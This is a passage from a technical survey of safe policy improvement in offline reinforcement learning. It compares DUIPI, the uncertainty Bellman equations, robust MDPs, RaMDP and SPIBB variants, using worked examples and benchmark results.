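Mixing can also be desirable in itself. Suppose two actions each have an estimated value of 1, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.2. With ξ = 2, either action alone scores 0.6. An even mixture has a standard deviation of 0.14 and scores 0.72, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be badly wrong. In a robust MDP with an (s,a)-rectangular set, diversification brings no such benefit. However, the iteration compares only single actions, so it would still end with a single action in a one-off choice. It finds mixtures only when the state can recur.

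In the 2010 chapter's test with two states and two actions, the policy was deterministic at ξ = 0. At ξ = 1, it took its preferred actions with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.78. At ξ = 4, a very cautious setting, these probabilities fell to 0.57 and 0.52, so the policy was close to random.

### Reading ξ as a confidence level

If the action value has a normal distribution, its true value exceeds Q − ξ√Var Q with probability F(ξ), where F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For ξ = 2, this probability is 97.7%. Scholl and colleagues write it as 1 − F(ξ), which would be 2.3%.

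We can test most of the premises behind this reading with a small example. A broken machine costs 1 per day until someone repairs it, and the discount factor is γ = 0.95. In the log, the machine stayed broken on 20 of 25 days. With α = 0, we estimate the probability of staying broken as 0.8 and the value as −1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.8) = −4.17.

| Version | Standard deviation | Lower limit at ξ = 2 | Posterior chance that the true value is lower |
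|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 1.29 | −6.75 | 9% |
| DUIPI | 0.61 | −5.39 | 25% |

The claimed chance is 2.3% in both cases, and the correct standard deviation under the posterior is 1.56.

The error in the full-covariance version comes from linearisation and the assumption of normality. The value is not a linear function of the probability. It falls to −6.9 if the probability is 0.9 and to −20 if it is 1, so errors in the probability can lower the value more than they can raise it. If each day earned 1 instead of costing 1, the long tail would be on the favourable side and the lower limit would be too cautious.

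DUIPI also assumes that errors are independent. It treats each additional day as a new source of error, even though the same unknown probability applies every day.

The prior has the most influence when data are scarce. After five successes in five trials, α = 0 gives an estimated success probability of 1 with no uncertainty. With α = 1, the estimate is 0.86, and the lower limit at ξ = 2 is 0.61. When Schneegass and colleagues drew the test environments from the same prior that the method used, its policies approximately matched the best ones at the chosen percentiles. However, an organisation can't count on having the right prior.

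Even if every premise holds, the limit applies to one action value at a time. With 100 state-action pairs and a 2.3% chance of error at each, some of the limits will probably fail. The limit is also an absolute lower bound, so the policy can replace a good baseline with a more certain alternative, as happens with the robust MDP. The organisation could add an acceptance test, or use the covariances to estimate the variance of J(π, P*) − J(π_B, P*) directly. In the ±10 example, that variance would be zero because both policies depend on the same state.

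### Actions missing from the log

In their experiments, Scholl and colleagues noticed that DUIPI sometimes chose state-action pairs that never occurred in the data. They added a rule that sets the probability of such an action to zero wherever possible. This greatly improved performance, and they used only the modified version in their comparison with SPIBB.

The rule was necessary because the prior assigns equal probability to every next state when an action has no visits. In a bad part of the environment, a jump to a random state looks like an improvement.

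Suppose that every state in the 25-state grid except the current one is worth about 0.5, and that a well-observed action in the current state is worth 0.3. With γ = 0.95, the untried action has an estimated value of about 0.47. With m = 4, DUIPI gives it a standard deviation of about 0.21 from the transition probabilities. DUIPI therefore chooses the untried action at ξ = 0.5, where its score is 0.37, but not at ξ = 1, where its score is 0.27. Correcting the covariances within each state-action pair would make this worse, because the next states have nearly equal values and there would be almost no transition uncertainty left to penalise.

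The variance measures the model's uncertainty given its prior. If the prior is wrong because most actions move only one square, no value of ξ fully corrects it. The rule of Scholl and colleagues also stops applying after a single visit.

### The original experiments

Schneegass and colleagues tested the full-covariance method on a 5 × 5 archery target. The archer can move the aim in four directions or shoot, with a 50% chance of a hit from the centre and 6% from a corner. The data-collection episodes are short, start at the centre and move at random, so the log contains little data on the edges. A lucky hit there can therefore distort the nominally optimal policy. The table shows the average reward over 50 runs when moves sometimes go wrong. The best possible average is 0.31.

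| Observations | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 3 | ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 2,500 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Moderate caution raises the average at every sample size, but with 100 observations ξ = 2 does much worse than no caution. A probable reason is that the variance formula for observed frequencies gives zero uncertainty to a position from which every shot has missed. A cautious policy then chooses that position, with its estimated reward of zero, over one with an uncertain chance of a hit.

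The method was also applied to a gas turbine. With 10,000 observations and a coarse division into 256 states, the average reward rose from 0.736 at ξ = 0 to 0.855 at ξ = 5. The best competing method scored 0.861 with ten times as much data. Under a normal distribution, ξ = 5 would mean a failure probability of three in ten million, so ξ served here as a tuning parameter, not a confidence level.

Hans and Udluft's histogram is better evidence of safety than these averages. For each setting on the 10 × 10 river, they computed 10,000 policies from 40,000 observations each. Taking uncertainty into account reduced the number of poor policies. With ξ = 0.5, the average reward also rose, while ξ = 1 reduced the number of poor policies further but lowered the average. DUIPI did worse with few observations and high ξ, because random exploration had collected most of its data near the start of the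 river, where rewards are low.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue and colleagues approached the same variance from the Bayesian side and derived an upper bound instead of an approximation. With discounting, their uncertainty Bellman equation is

u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + γ² Σ_{s′,a′} π(a′|s′) P̄(s′|s,a) u(s′,a′)

where P̄ is the posterior mean of the transition probabilities. The local uncertainty ν(s,a) is the variance of the mean reward plus

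Q_max² Σ_s′ Var P(s′|s,a) / P̄(s′|s,a)

where Q_max is the largest possible absolute action value. With a Dirichlet prior, ν is at most a constant divided by the visit count.

DUIPI squares the probabilities that multiply the variances at the next states, which is correct only if the errors at different next states are independent. The uncertainty Bellman equation does not square them, so its result is an upper bound even if those errors are perfectly correlated. But its local term makes the bound loose. In the example with two equally good next states and Q_max = 10, the equation gives a standard deviation of 2, while DUIPI gives 1.4 and the true value is zero.

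O'Donoghue and colleagues designed the equation for exploration, where an agent seeks out uncertain actions. With a neural network that learned u during play, their method beat the standard exploration rule on 51 of 57 Atari games. This result supports using u to decide where to explore, but it does not test whether subtracting √u gives a safe lower limit.

### An equation for the exact variance

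Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, replace the bound with an equality. For a fixed policy, let V_P be the value function under a model P drawn from the posterior, and V̄ its posterior mean. The variance U(s) of V_P(s) satisfies

U(s) = γ² w(s) + γ² Σ_{a,s′} π(a|s) P̄(s′|s,a) U(s′)

with the local term

w(s) = Var_{s′∼P̄}[ V̄(s′) ] − E_P[ Var_{s′∼P}[ V_P(s′) ] ]

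The variances in w also cover the policy's random choice of action. The first variance contains all the uncertainty about the next value. The subtracted term is the average part due to chance in the environment, which more data could not remove. Zhou and others had earlier obtained a tighter upper bound than O'Donoghue and colleagues, but it omitted part of this correction.

The toy example of Luis and colleagues shows the difference. Its numbers correspond to a process that reaches a second state with probability 0.6 or 0.7 and otherwise earns nothing. The second state is worth 40 or 50, and all four combinations are equally likely. The starting value is therefore 24, 28, 30 or 35, with a variance of 15.7. The bound of Zhou and others gives 21.3. First-order propagation, the method from 2008, gives 45² × 0.0025 + 0.65² × 25 = 15.6, which is almost exact here. Luis and colleagues describe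 that method as assuming a normal distribution, but it needs this assumption only to interpret ξ, not to update the variance.

The exact local term can be negative, and is −0.6 at the start of this example. If the equation's assumptions fail, it can produce a negative variance. Luis and colleagues therefore usually raise negative local terms to zero, which restores an upper bound (16.25 in the example).

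The equality holds only if the transition probabilities of different states are independent and no state occurs twice in an episode. Adding the time step to the state removes all loops, so Luis and colleagues call the second assumption non-restrictive. But adding it also gives each copy of a state its own unknown probabilities, whereas the copies share them in the original problem. For the broken machine, the exact standard deviation in the model without loops is 0.48, and the bound of Zhou and others gives 0.59. The correct value for the real machine is 1.56, so neither equation is safe as an upper bound when states recur.

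An alternative is to draw many models from the posterior, compute the policy's value in each and take the variance of those values. This needs no linearisation and handles loops correctly, but requires solving one Bellman equation per model. Luis and colleagues included it in their exploration experiments, where it gave larger variances than the equations and learned more slowly. On their seven-room grid, which contains loops, the larger variances may have been more accurate. Underestimating the variance can speed up exploration, but in safe policy improvement it makes the lower limit too high.

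### Use with fixed datasets

For a fixed dataset, the optimisation subtracts the uncertainty instead of adding it. Choosing actions this way requires the variance of each action value. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) proves the corresponding equation for Q under the same two assumptions.

*Mind Dreamer* (2026) derives the factor γ² from a discounted sum of errors that it assumes are independent, so it too understates the variance when the same error recurs at every step.

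Methods based on neural networks often measure disagreement instead of solving a variance equation. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises the spread between several estimated Q-functions, which agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. Training a separate network for each estimate takes a lot of computation, which the framework is designed to reduce.

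*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the variance of a model ensemble can mix estimation error with randomness in the environment, as MOPO's original penalty does. The subtraction in Luis and colleagues' equation separates the two.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) tests whether the estimated value stays below the true return, which is the property that matters most for safety. Its standard setting uses ten learned models and a pessimistic subset of five. In the reported learning curve, the estimate stayed below the true return throughout training and followed it closely. The estimated action values also fell when the models' uncertainty rose.

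## How conservative the methods are in theory and in experiments

Researchers prove guarantees for these methods using error bounds that cover almost any dataset, but usually run the methods with a parameter tuned by hand. Except for its last column, the table describes the methods as they appear in the proofs.

| Method | What it is pessimistic about | Baseline policy needed? | Guarantee | Main computation | Parameter tuned in practice |
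|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MDP with acceptance test | each policy's return, in a separate model | for the test | no worse than the baseline, with probability 1 − δ | robust dynamic programming | δ |
| Minimising baseline regret | the gain over the baseline, in a shared model | yes | the same, without a test | NP-hard | δ |
| Zero-error heuristic | every action except the baseline's | yes | none without a test | robust dynamic programming | δ |
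| Reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP) with acceptance test | the reward at every pair | for the test | the same as the robust MDP | ordinary dynamic programming | κ |
| Uncertainty propagation (DUIPI) | each action value | no | approximate lower limit on each value | ordinary dynamic programming, for values and variances | ξ |
| Baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) | no values, but it restricts the policy where data are scarce | yes, or an estimate of it | at most ζ worse than the baseline, with probability 1 − δ | ordinary dynamic programming | N_∧ |

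Three of these methods guarantee a policy no worse than the baseline, without allowing even a small loss. RaMDP is the most conservative of the three, because a policy's adjusted return never exceeds its worst-case return. Minimising baseline regret is the least conservative, although all three have the same bound on how far their return can fall below the optimal return.

SPIBB does not fit into this order. Once a state-action pair has N_∧ visits, SPIBB treats the pair's estimate as exact, which is less cautious than any of the three. But it also keeps a bad action that the baseline rarely takes, even when the few observations of that action all suggest it is bad.

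### Results on the gridworld

Laroche and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using the 5 × 5 grid described at the start. They generated logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories with the baseline, used every method to train a policy on each log, and calculated each policy's true return. They repeated this 100,000 times, so the 1%-CVaR is the mean return of the 1,000 worst runs.

| Method | Mean return | Worst 1% of runs |
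|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum | above the baseline, far from the best policy | poor, sometimes even with very large logs |
| Robust MDP, without its test | below the nominal optimum | too low to appear on the chart |
| RaMDP, κ = 0.003, without its test | one of the two best | below the baseline for small logs |
| SPIBB | slightly behind the two best | safe, except with a low threshold and 10 trajectories |
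| SPIBB variant that can lower rare actions | one of the two best | above the baseline |

The robust policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log contained the most data. They did not head for the goal because, given the error bound, doing so is worth almost nothing in the worst case. With 100 visits to a state-action pair, the bound is about 0.71, so the probability of moving in the intended direction can fall from 75% to about 40%. The goal is eight moves from the start, and the probability that all eight go in the intended direction is 10% in the nominal model but only about 0.06% if every move has its worst-case probability.

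Laroche and colleagues' uncertainty set also allows each estimated reward to be wrong by up to e(s,a)R_max. After 100 visits to a state-action pair, an estimated reward of 0 could be lowered to −0.71, while reaching the goal earns only 1. If their solver used this allowance, a policy that stayed among often-visited pairs would lose the least. Petrik and colleagues' version avoids this problem because it assumes the rewards are known.

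Laroche and colleagues tried values of δ from 0.05 to 1 and found that they made little difference, as the error bound would suggest. With the acceptance test, the algorithm returned the baseline for every log of fewer than 50,000 trajectories.

### Results on random environments

A single grid could favour one method by chance, so Laroche and colleagues also generated a new environment for each run. Each had 50 states and four actions, and each action could lead to four next states. The only reward was 1 for reaching a goal, which they placed where it was hardest to reach. They set the quality of the baseline with a number η:

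J(π_B, P*) = η · (return of the best policy) + (1 − η) · (return of a uniformly random policy)

With a weak baseline (η = 0.1), the nominal optimum and RaMDP did best both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB was too conservative with small logs because it kept copying a bad policy. With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), the SPIBB variant had the best average, followed by RaMDP, SPIBB and the nominal optimum. Only the two SPIBB methods were close to safe. RaMDP fell below the baseline in its worst runs across a large range of settings, mainly with strong baselines or small logs.

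These results use a normalised score in which 0 is the baseline's return and 1 the best possible. Laroche and colleagues consider −0.5 still a good score for a strong baseline. The best return averages about 0.6 and no return is negative, so a baseline with η = 0.9 falls at most about 0.06 short of the best policy, and a score of −0.5 means a return at most 0.03 below the baseline's. Whether that loss counts as safe depends on the slack ζ the organisation accepts.

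Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, repeated this comparison with a less rigid form of SPIBB. Soft-SPIBB gives each state an error budget ε and allows any policy that satisfies

Σ_a e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_B(a|s)| ≤ ε

For example, if two actions have error bounds of 0.2 and 0.8, a budget of 0.1 lets the policy move 0.1 of probability from one to the other. Ordinary SPIBB would let it move either none of the probability or all of it.

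The Soft-SPIBB experiments added a second, easier-to-reach goal after the baseline was constructed, so a policy could gain a lot by departing from the baseline. With η = 0.9, the nominal optimum and RaMDP had the highest average performance but were unsafe, while Soft-SPIBB had a higher average than SPIBB and was safer. Even in the worst 0.1% of runs, Soft-SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline only with η = 0.9 and fewer than 20 trajectories.

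Scholl and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions on similar random environments and on Wet Chicken, the river problem used earlier to time DUIPI. Their version of the river has 25 states and five actions. A simple rule that steers towards the middle of the river but acts randomly 10% of the time gets a return of 29.8, compared with 43.1 for the best policy and 20.7 for choosing every action at random.

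In both problems, methods that lower the estimated values tended to have the best averages, and methods that restrict the policy usually did best in their worst 1% of runs. DUIPI was an exception, with the best results in the worst 1% of runs on the random environments once the logs were large, but it did poorly on Wet Chicken. Scholl and colleagues attribute its poor results there to the difficulty of estimating variance in a more complex environment.

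The diagonal approximation may also have contributed, because it overstates the uncertainty when all next states have high, similar values. On the river, the boat keeps earning rewards wherever it is, so all states have fairly high values. In the random environments, by contrast, values range between 0 and 1 and depend strongly on the distance to the goal.

### How well tuned parameters transfer

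All these studies tuned their parameters in the true environment. An organisation with only logged data has to take its parameter values from elsewhere, so it matters how much the best values vary.

| Parameter | Random environments, 2019 | Random environments, 2022 | Wet Chicken, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ (RaMDP) | 0.003 | 0.05 | 2 |
| ξ (DUIPI) | not tested | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| N_∧ (SPIBB) | 10 | 10 | 7 |

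Between the two problems of Scholl and colleagues, the count threshold hardly changes, while ξ increases by a factor of 5 and κ by a factor of 40. Most of the change in κ comes from the difference in reward size. At 100 visits per state-action pair, the penalties add up to about 7% of the best return in the random environments and about 9% on the river. An organisation that knows roughly how large its returns are could therefore start with a penalty of this relative size, although two problems are little evidence for a general rule.

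The two values of κ for random environments are harder to reconcile. Nadjahi and colleagues found that RaMDP stopped trying to reach the goal when κ was 0.0035 or more, yet Scholl and colleagues chose 0.05 for very similar environments. This gap supports the suspicion, raised earlier for the gridworld, that the 2019 experiments applied a larger penalty than their formula implies. Anyone who uses κ = 0.003 with the published formula may get almost no penalty.

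DUIPI's tuned values of ξ are too small for its lower limit to hold with high confidence. Under a normal distribution, the true value exceeds this limit with a probability of 54% at ξ = 0.1 and 69% at ξ = 0.5. These settings correct for overestimation, but an organisation could not rely on the limits they give.

SPIBB also tolerated changes in its threshold N_∧ better than RaMDP tolerated changes in κ. On the gridworld, raising N_∧ made SPIBB's policy more conservative, but a value of 20 came close to the best return with large logs, whereas RaMDP worked only in the narrow range of κ described earlier. On a simulated helicopter with continuous states, Laroche and colleagues replaced visit counts with a measure of how many similar states the log contained. Over 300 runs, SPIBB's mean beat the baseline's with any threshold of 1 or more, and its worst 10% of runs beat the baseline's with a threshold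 of 8 or more. RaMDP stayed far below the baseline for every κ tested between 0.001 and 0.1.

### How fair the comparisons are

The inventors of SPIBB ran the comparisons in the two 2019 papers, and Udluft, one of the inventors of DUIPI, co-authored the 2022 comparison. In all three papers, the method with the best overall safety results was one the paper introduced. No one with a stake in robust MDPs tuned the robust MDP method. These facts do not make the results wrong, and the code is public.

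Removing the acceptance tests affects the interpretation more. With its test, the robust MDP would have matched the baseline exactly, even in its worst runs. The benchmark therefore shows that the complete method gave no improvement on these logs, not that it was unsafe. Petrik and colleagues do not claim that the method is safe without the test. Tuning RaMDP's penalty also voids its guarantee, so its catastrophic runs do not contradict any theorem.

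None of these studies tests minimising baseline regret, even with the zero-error heuristic. Scholl and colleagues describe RaMDP as the approximation that Petrik and colleagues derived after proving NP-hardness, but that approximation was the zero-error heuristic. Scholl and colleagues also left out the robust MDP because of its poor results in 2019. The robust MDP's reputation as uncompetitive is therefore based largely on a single implementation that omitted the acceptance test.

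The baselines suited SPIBB. In the random environments, Laroche and colleagues derived them from the true values of the best policy and then added noise. Actions that these baselines rarely take are usually bad, so copying the baseline or taking its rare actions even less often is likely to work well. Two later changes reduce this advantage. Nadjahi and colleagues added the second goal, and Scholl and colleagues used a hand-written rule as the baseline on the river. SPIBB methods still had the best worst-case results in both tests.

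SPIBB's proof also requires a log generated by the baseline. In the gridworld test with randomly collected data, both SPIBB methods still did significantly better than the others, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was at most 10 and the log had at most 20 trajectories. RaMDP no longer improved on the nominal optimum.

The 1%-CVaR also measures something different from the guarantee. A method that loses everything in 0.5% of runs satisfies a guarantee with δ = 0.05 but can have a terrible 1%-CVaR, while one that falls slightly below the baseline in 20% of runs violates a strict guarantee but may have a tolerable 1%-CVaR. An organisation that cares about rare disasters learns more from the CVaR than from δ, although a good CVaR in someone else's simulator is not a proof of safety.

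### How much data SPIBB's own guarantee needs

On the gridworld, where no return exceeds 1, SPIBB's formula for N_∧, given at the start, yields 33 million for a slack of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The new policy may depart from the baseline only at state-action pairs visited at least that many times. If the baseline visits all 25 states equally often and takes some action 1% of the time, the log must contain about 80 billion transitions for that action to reach this count in every state.

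Laroche and colleagues also give a condition under which the nominal optimum is safe without any restriction. It requires 8.2 million visits, a quarter of SPIBB's threshold, but to every state-action pair. The difference comes from a lemma SPIBB uses to bound the error in the action values. Laroche and colleagues suspect this bound is twice as large as necessary but have not proved it. If they are right, SPIBB's threshold also falls to 8.2 million.

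The 33 million is the product of four factors:

- 100 comes from the slack, because halving the permitted loss requires four times as much data.
- 400 comes from the discount factor, as 1/(1−γ)².
- 32 comes from constants in the proof.
- About 26 is the logarithm, which covers all pairs and all sets of next states.

The exact theorem is somewhat less conservative than the formula for N_∧, because it subtracts the estimated improvement from the slack. If the new policy's return in the nominal model is 0.2 above the baseline's, 8.2 million visits are enough to remove the slack. The subtraction does not help at the thresholds people use. With N_∧ = 20, the theorem allows a loss of about 128 before subtracting the estimated improvement, although no policy in the grid can lose more than 1.

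Tuning therefore removes SPIBB's guarantee just as it removes RaMDP's, and the two methods depart from theory by similar factors. Estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of visits, so lowering SPIBB's threshold from 33 million to 20 allows errors about 1,300 times as large. RaMDP's tuned κ of 0.003 is about 2,200 times smaller than the theoretical value for returns of at most 1. So theory does not explain why SPIBB was safer in the experiments. A more likely reason is that when data are scarce, SPIBB copies a policy that works, whereas RaMDP still relies on an uncertain estimate and lowers it only slightly.

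The safety claim for Soft-SPIBB had a more basic flaw. Nadjahi and colleagues assumed that the error bound at the next state-action pair, averaged over what the baseline does next, is less than 1/γ times the bound at the current pair, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues showed that this can fail when one action leads to n states with equal probability. Each state then receives about 1/n of the visits, so the error bound there is about √n times as large. For γ above 0.71, two next states are enough to break the assumption. In the random environments, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied it for any γ above 0.6.

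The repaired method requires that, in every state, the new policy's actions have at least as high an average return in the logged data as the baseline's. The new policy can then fall below the baseline by at most εG_max/(1−γ), where G_max is the largest possible return in absolute value. The tuned value in the random environments was ε = 2. With γ = 0.95, the bound allows a loss of 40 times the largest return, so the repaired guarantee is also vacuous at the settings that work best.

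### Testing the bounds

Scholl and colleagues then tested parameters chosen to give a useful guarantee instead of the best performance. They used the river again, with a baseline that takes 20% of its actions at random and has a return of 29.5. They aimed for 99% confidence and, for the methods based on a slack, a loss of at most 8.

They had to leave out SPIBB because they calculated that it would need a threshold of 1,832,114 visits and would return the baseline unless the log contained far more than 10 million steps. The printed threshold corresponds to δ = 0.95. For the stated δ of 0.05, the formula gives about 2.07 million, which strengthens their conclusion.

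The table shows the mean return of the worst 1% of runs for the other methods. The repaired Soft-SPIBB appears twice, once with Hoeffding's inequality and once with an inequality that also uses the observed variance of the returns. Its guaranteed return is 21.5 in every row.

| Steps in the log | Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Soft-SPIBB, variance-based | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
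| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With up to 50,000 steps of data, DUIPI only removed the baseline's random actions. Its lower limit reached the baseline's true return at 100,000 steps and far exceeded it at 500,000. An organisation with 500,000 steps could have promised most of the available improvement in advance. That amount of data averages 4,000 steps for each of the 125 state-action pairs, a lot for such a small problem but far below the 2 million per pair that SPIBB needs.

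None of the limits failed in 10,000 runs, although a confidence level of 99% would allow about 100 failures. This result is reassuring for DUIPI but not conclusive, because the runs covered only one problem with plentiful data, and DUIPI's variance formula can underestimate as well as overestimate, as the example of the broken machine showed. The guarantee for the repaired Soft-SPIBB does not fully cover this experiment, because its proof requires independent returns and the returns after successive visits in a single long trajectory overlap.

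DUIPI became more conservative when Scholl and colleagues raised its confidence level from 99% to 99.9%. It then kept the baseline's main actions for every log of fewer than 500,000 steps. At 500,000 steps, performance in its worst 1% of runs fell from 37.7 to 35.4. At a million steps, the change made no difference.

### Tighter bounds for the same algorithm

Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the logarithm in SPIBB's threshold by using the two-way branches mentioned at the start. If an action can lead to states 1, 2 or 3, the process first moves either to state 1 or to an auxiliary state, which then leads to state 2 or 3. Discounting applies only in the original states, so every policy keeps its return.

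An error bound for two outcomes contains 2² where the original has 2^|S|. The transformation creates more pairs to cover, at most |S|²|A|², but this number also appears only inside the logarithm. The new threshold is

N_∧ = 32 V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · log( 8|S|²|A|² / δ )

The branches exist only in the proof. The algorithm and the log stay the same.

A second version replaces the general inequality with the exact posterior distribution for the probability of a two-outcome event, with a uniform prior. The threshold then has no closed formula, but a computer can search for it. For the gridworld with a slack of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the three versions compare as follows.

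| Bound | Visits required per pair |
|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 33 million |
| Two-way branches | 18 million |
| Two-way branches, exact posterior | 13 million |

The advantage grows with the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues report that the first two bounds differ by a factor of ten at around 100 states, but their formulas give a factor of about five there and reach ten at about 250 states. They acknowledge that requiring over 10 million visits per pair at 100 states is infeasible.

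In their experiments, they therefore picked a practical threshold for the original SPIBB, calculated the slack it implies, and found the lower thresholds that give the same slack under the new bounds. On the gridworld, a threshold of 20 becomes about 11. They ran 1,000 repetitions on the gridworld, Wet Chicken and a 376-state resource-gathering problem. The new thresholds led to earlier improvements in all three, and on the gridworld the exact-posterior version needed about half as much data as the original to start improving.

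This is good evidence that a lower threshold can work, but the tighter theory adds little to that evidence. All three versions have the same slack, which is larger than any possible loss, so their guarantees are uninformative. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 11 by trial and error would have produced the same policies and an equally uninformative guarantee. Better inequalities reduce only the last of the four factors in SPIBB's threshold, and the product of the other three is more than a million.

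### Combining or replacing worst-case caution

An organisation could combine SPIBB's restriction on policies with the lower value estimates of robust MDPs by choosing the policy with the best worst-case return among those SPIBB allows. This can do worse than SPIBB alone. In the earlier choice between a known return of 1 and the baseline's action, which returns 3 with probability 2/3, suppose N_∧ is 10 and two thirds of the trials succeed. With three trials, the restriction requires the policy to keep the baseline's action. With 12 or 15 trials, the restriction no longer applies, but the action's lowest plausible return is still below 1, so the combined method abandons it. SPIBB alone keeps the action because the action's estimated return is 2. A combined method therefore needs to evaluate the worst-case difference from the baseline, or include a test before deployment.

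Another approach is to average over all plausible models instead of looking for the worst one. The organisation draws models from a posterior distribution and looks for the policy with the highest average return. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* pursues this aim with neural networks. In the last example, with two successes in three trials and a uniform prior, the baseline's action has an average return of 1.8. Averaging therefore keeps that action, whereas the robust MDP switches to the one with a known return of 1.

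Averaging alone is not safe, though. In the example with ten rarely tried actions, a rare action that succeeded in both its trials has an average success probability of 0.75 under a uniform prior. The usual action has about 0.60, so averaging leads to the same mistake as the nominal optimum in 61% of logs. A prior under which most actions succeed about 30% of the time would prevent this, but the organisation would have to know that rate in advance.

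Posterior samples are more useful for testing a candidate policy. For each sampled model P, the organisation calculates J(π, P) − J(π_B, P), and it deploys the candidate only if the difference is positive in at least 95% of the samples. This checks the Bayesian safety condition that Laroche and colleagues start from, with ζ = 0. The test compares both policies in the same model, so uncertainty that affects them equally cancels out. It also avoids the NP-hard search for the worst model, and 1,000 samples require only 2,000 ordinary policy evaluations.

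In the ±10 example, the better policy gains 1 in every sample and passes immediately, whereas the acceptance test needs 2,952 visits. In the example with ten rare actions, the test rejects a policy that always takes the rare action with two successes, because that policy has about a 20% chance of being worse than the baseline. If 6 of the 20 trials of rare actions succeeded, which is the expected number, always taking the usual action beats the baseline with a probability of about 99.6%. The test accepts this policy and gains the improvement from 0.57 to 0.60 that SPIBB misses.

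The guarantee depends on the prior. A uniform prior over all next states is harmless for an action with two outcomes, but in the 25-state grid it makes long jumps too likely, as DUIPI's prior does. With few visits, the sampled models would then all overestimate the probability of long jumps, and a policy could pass the test in every one of them and still fail in the real environment.
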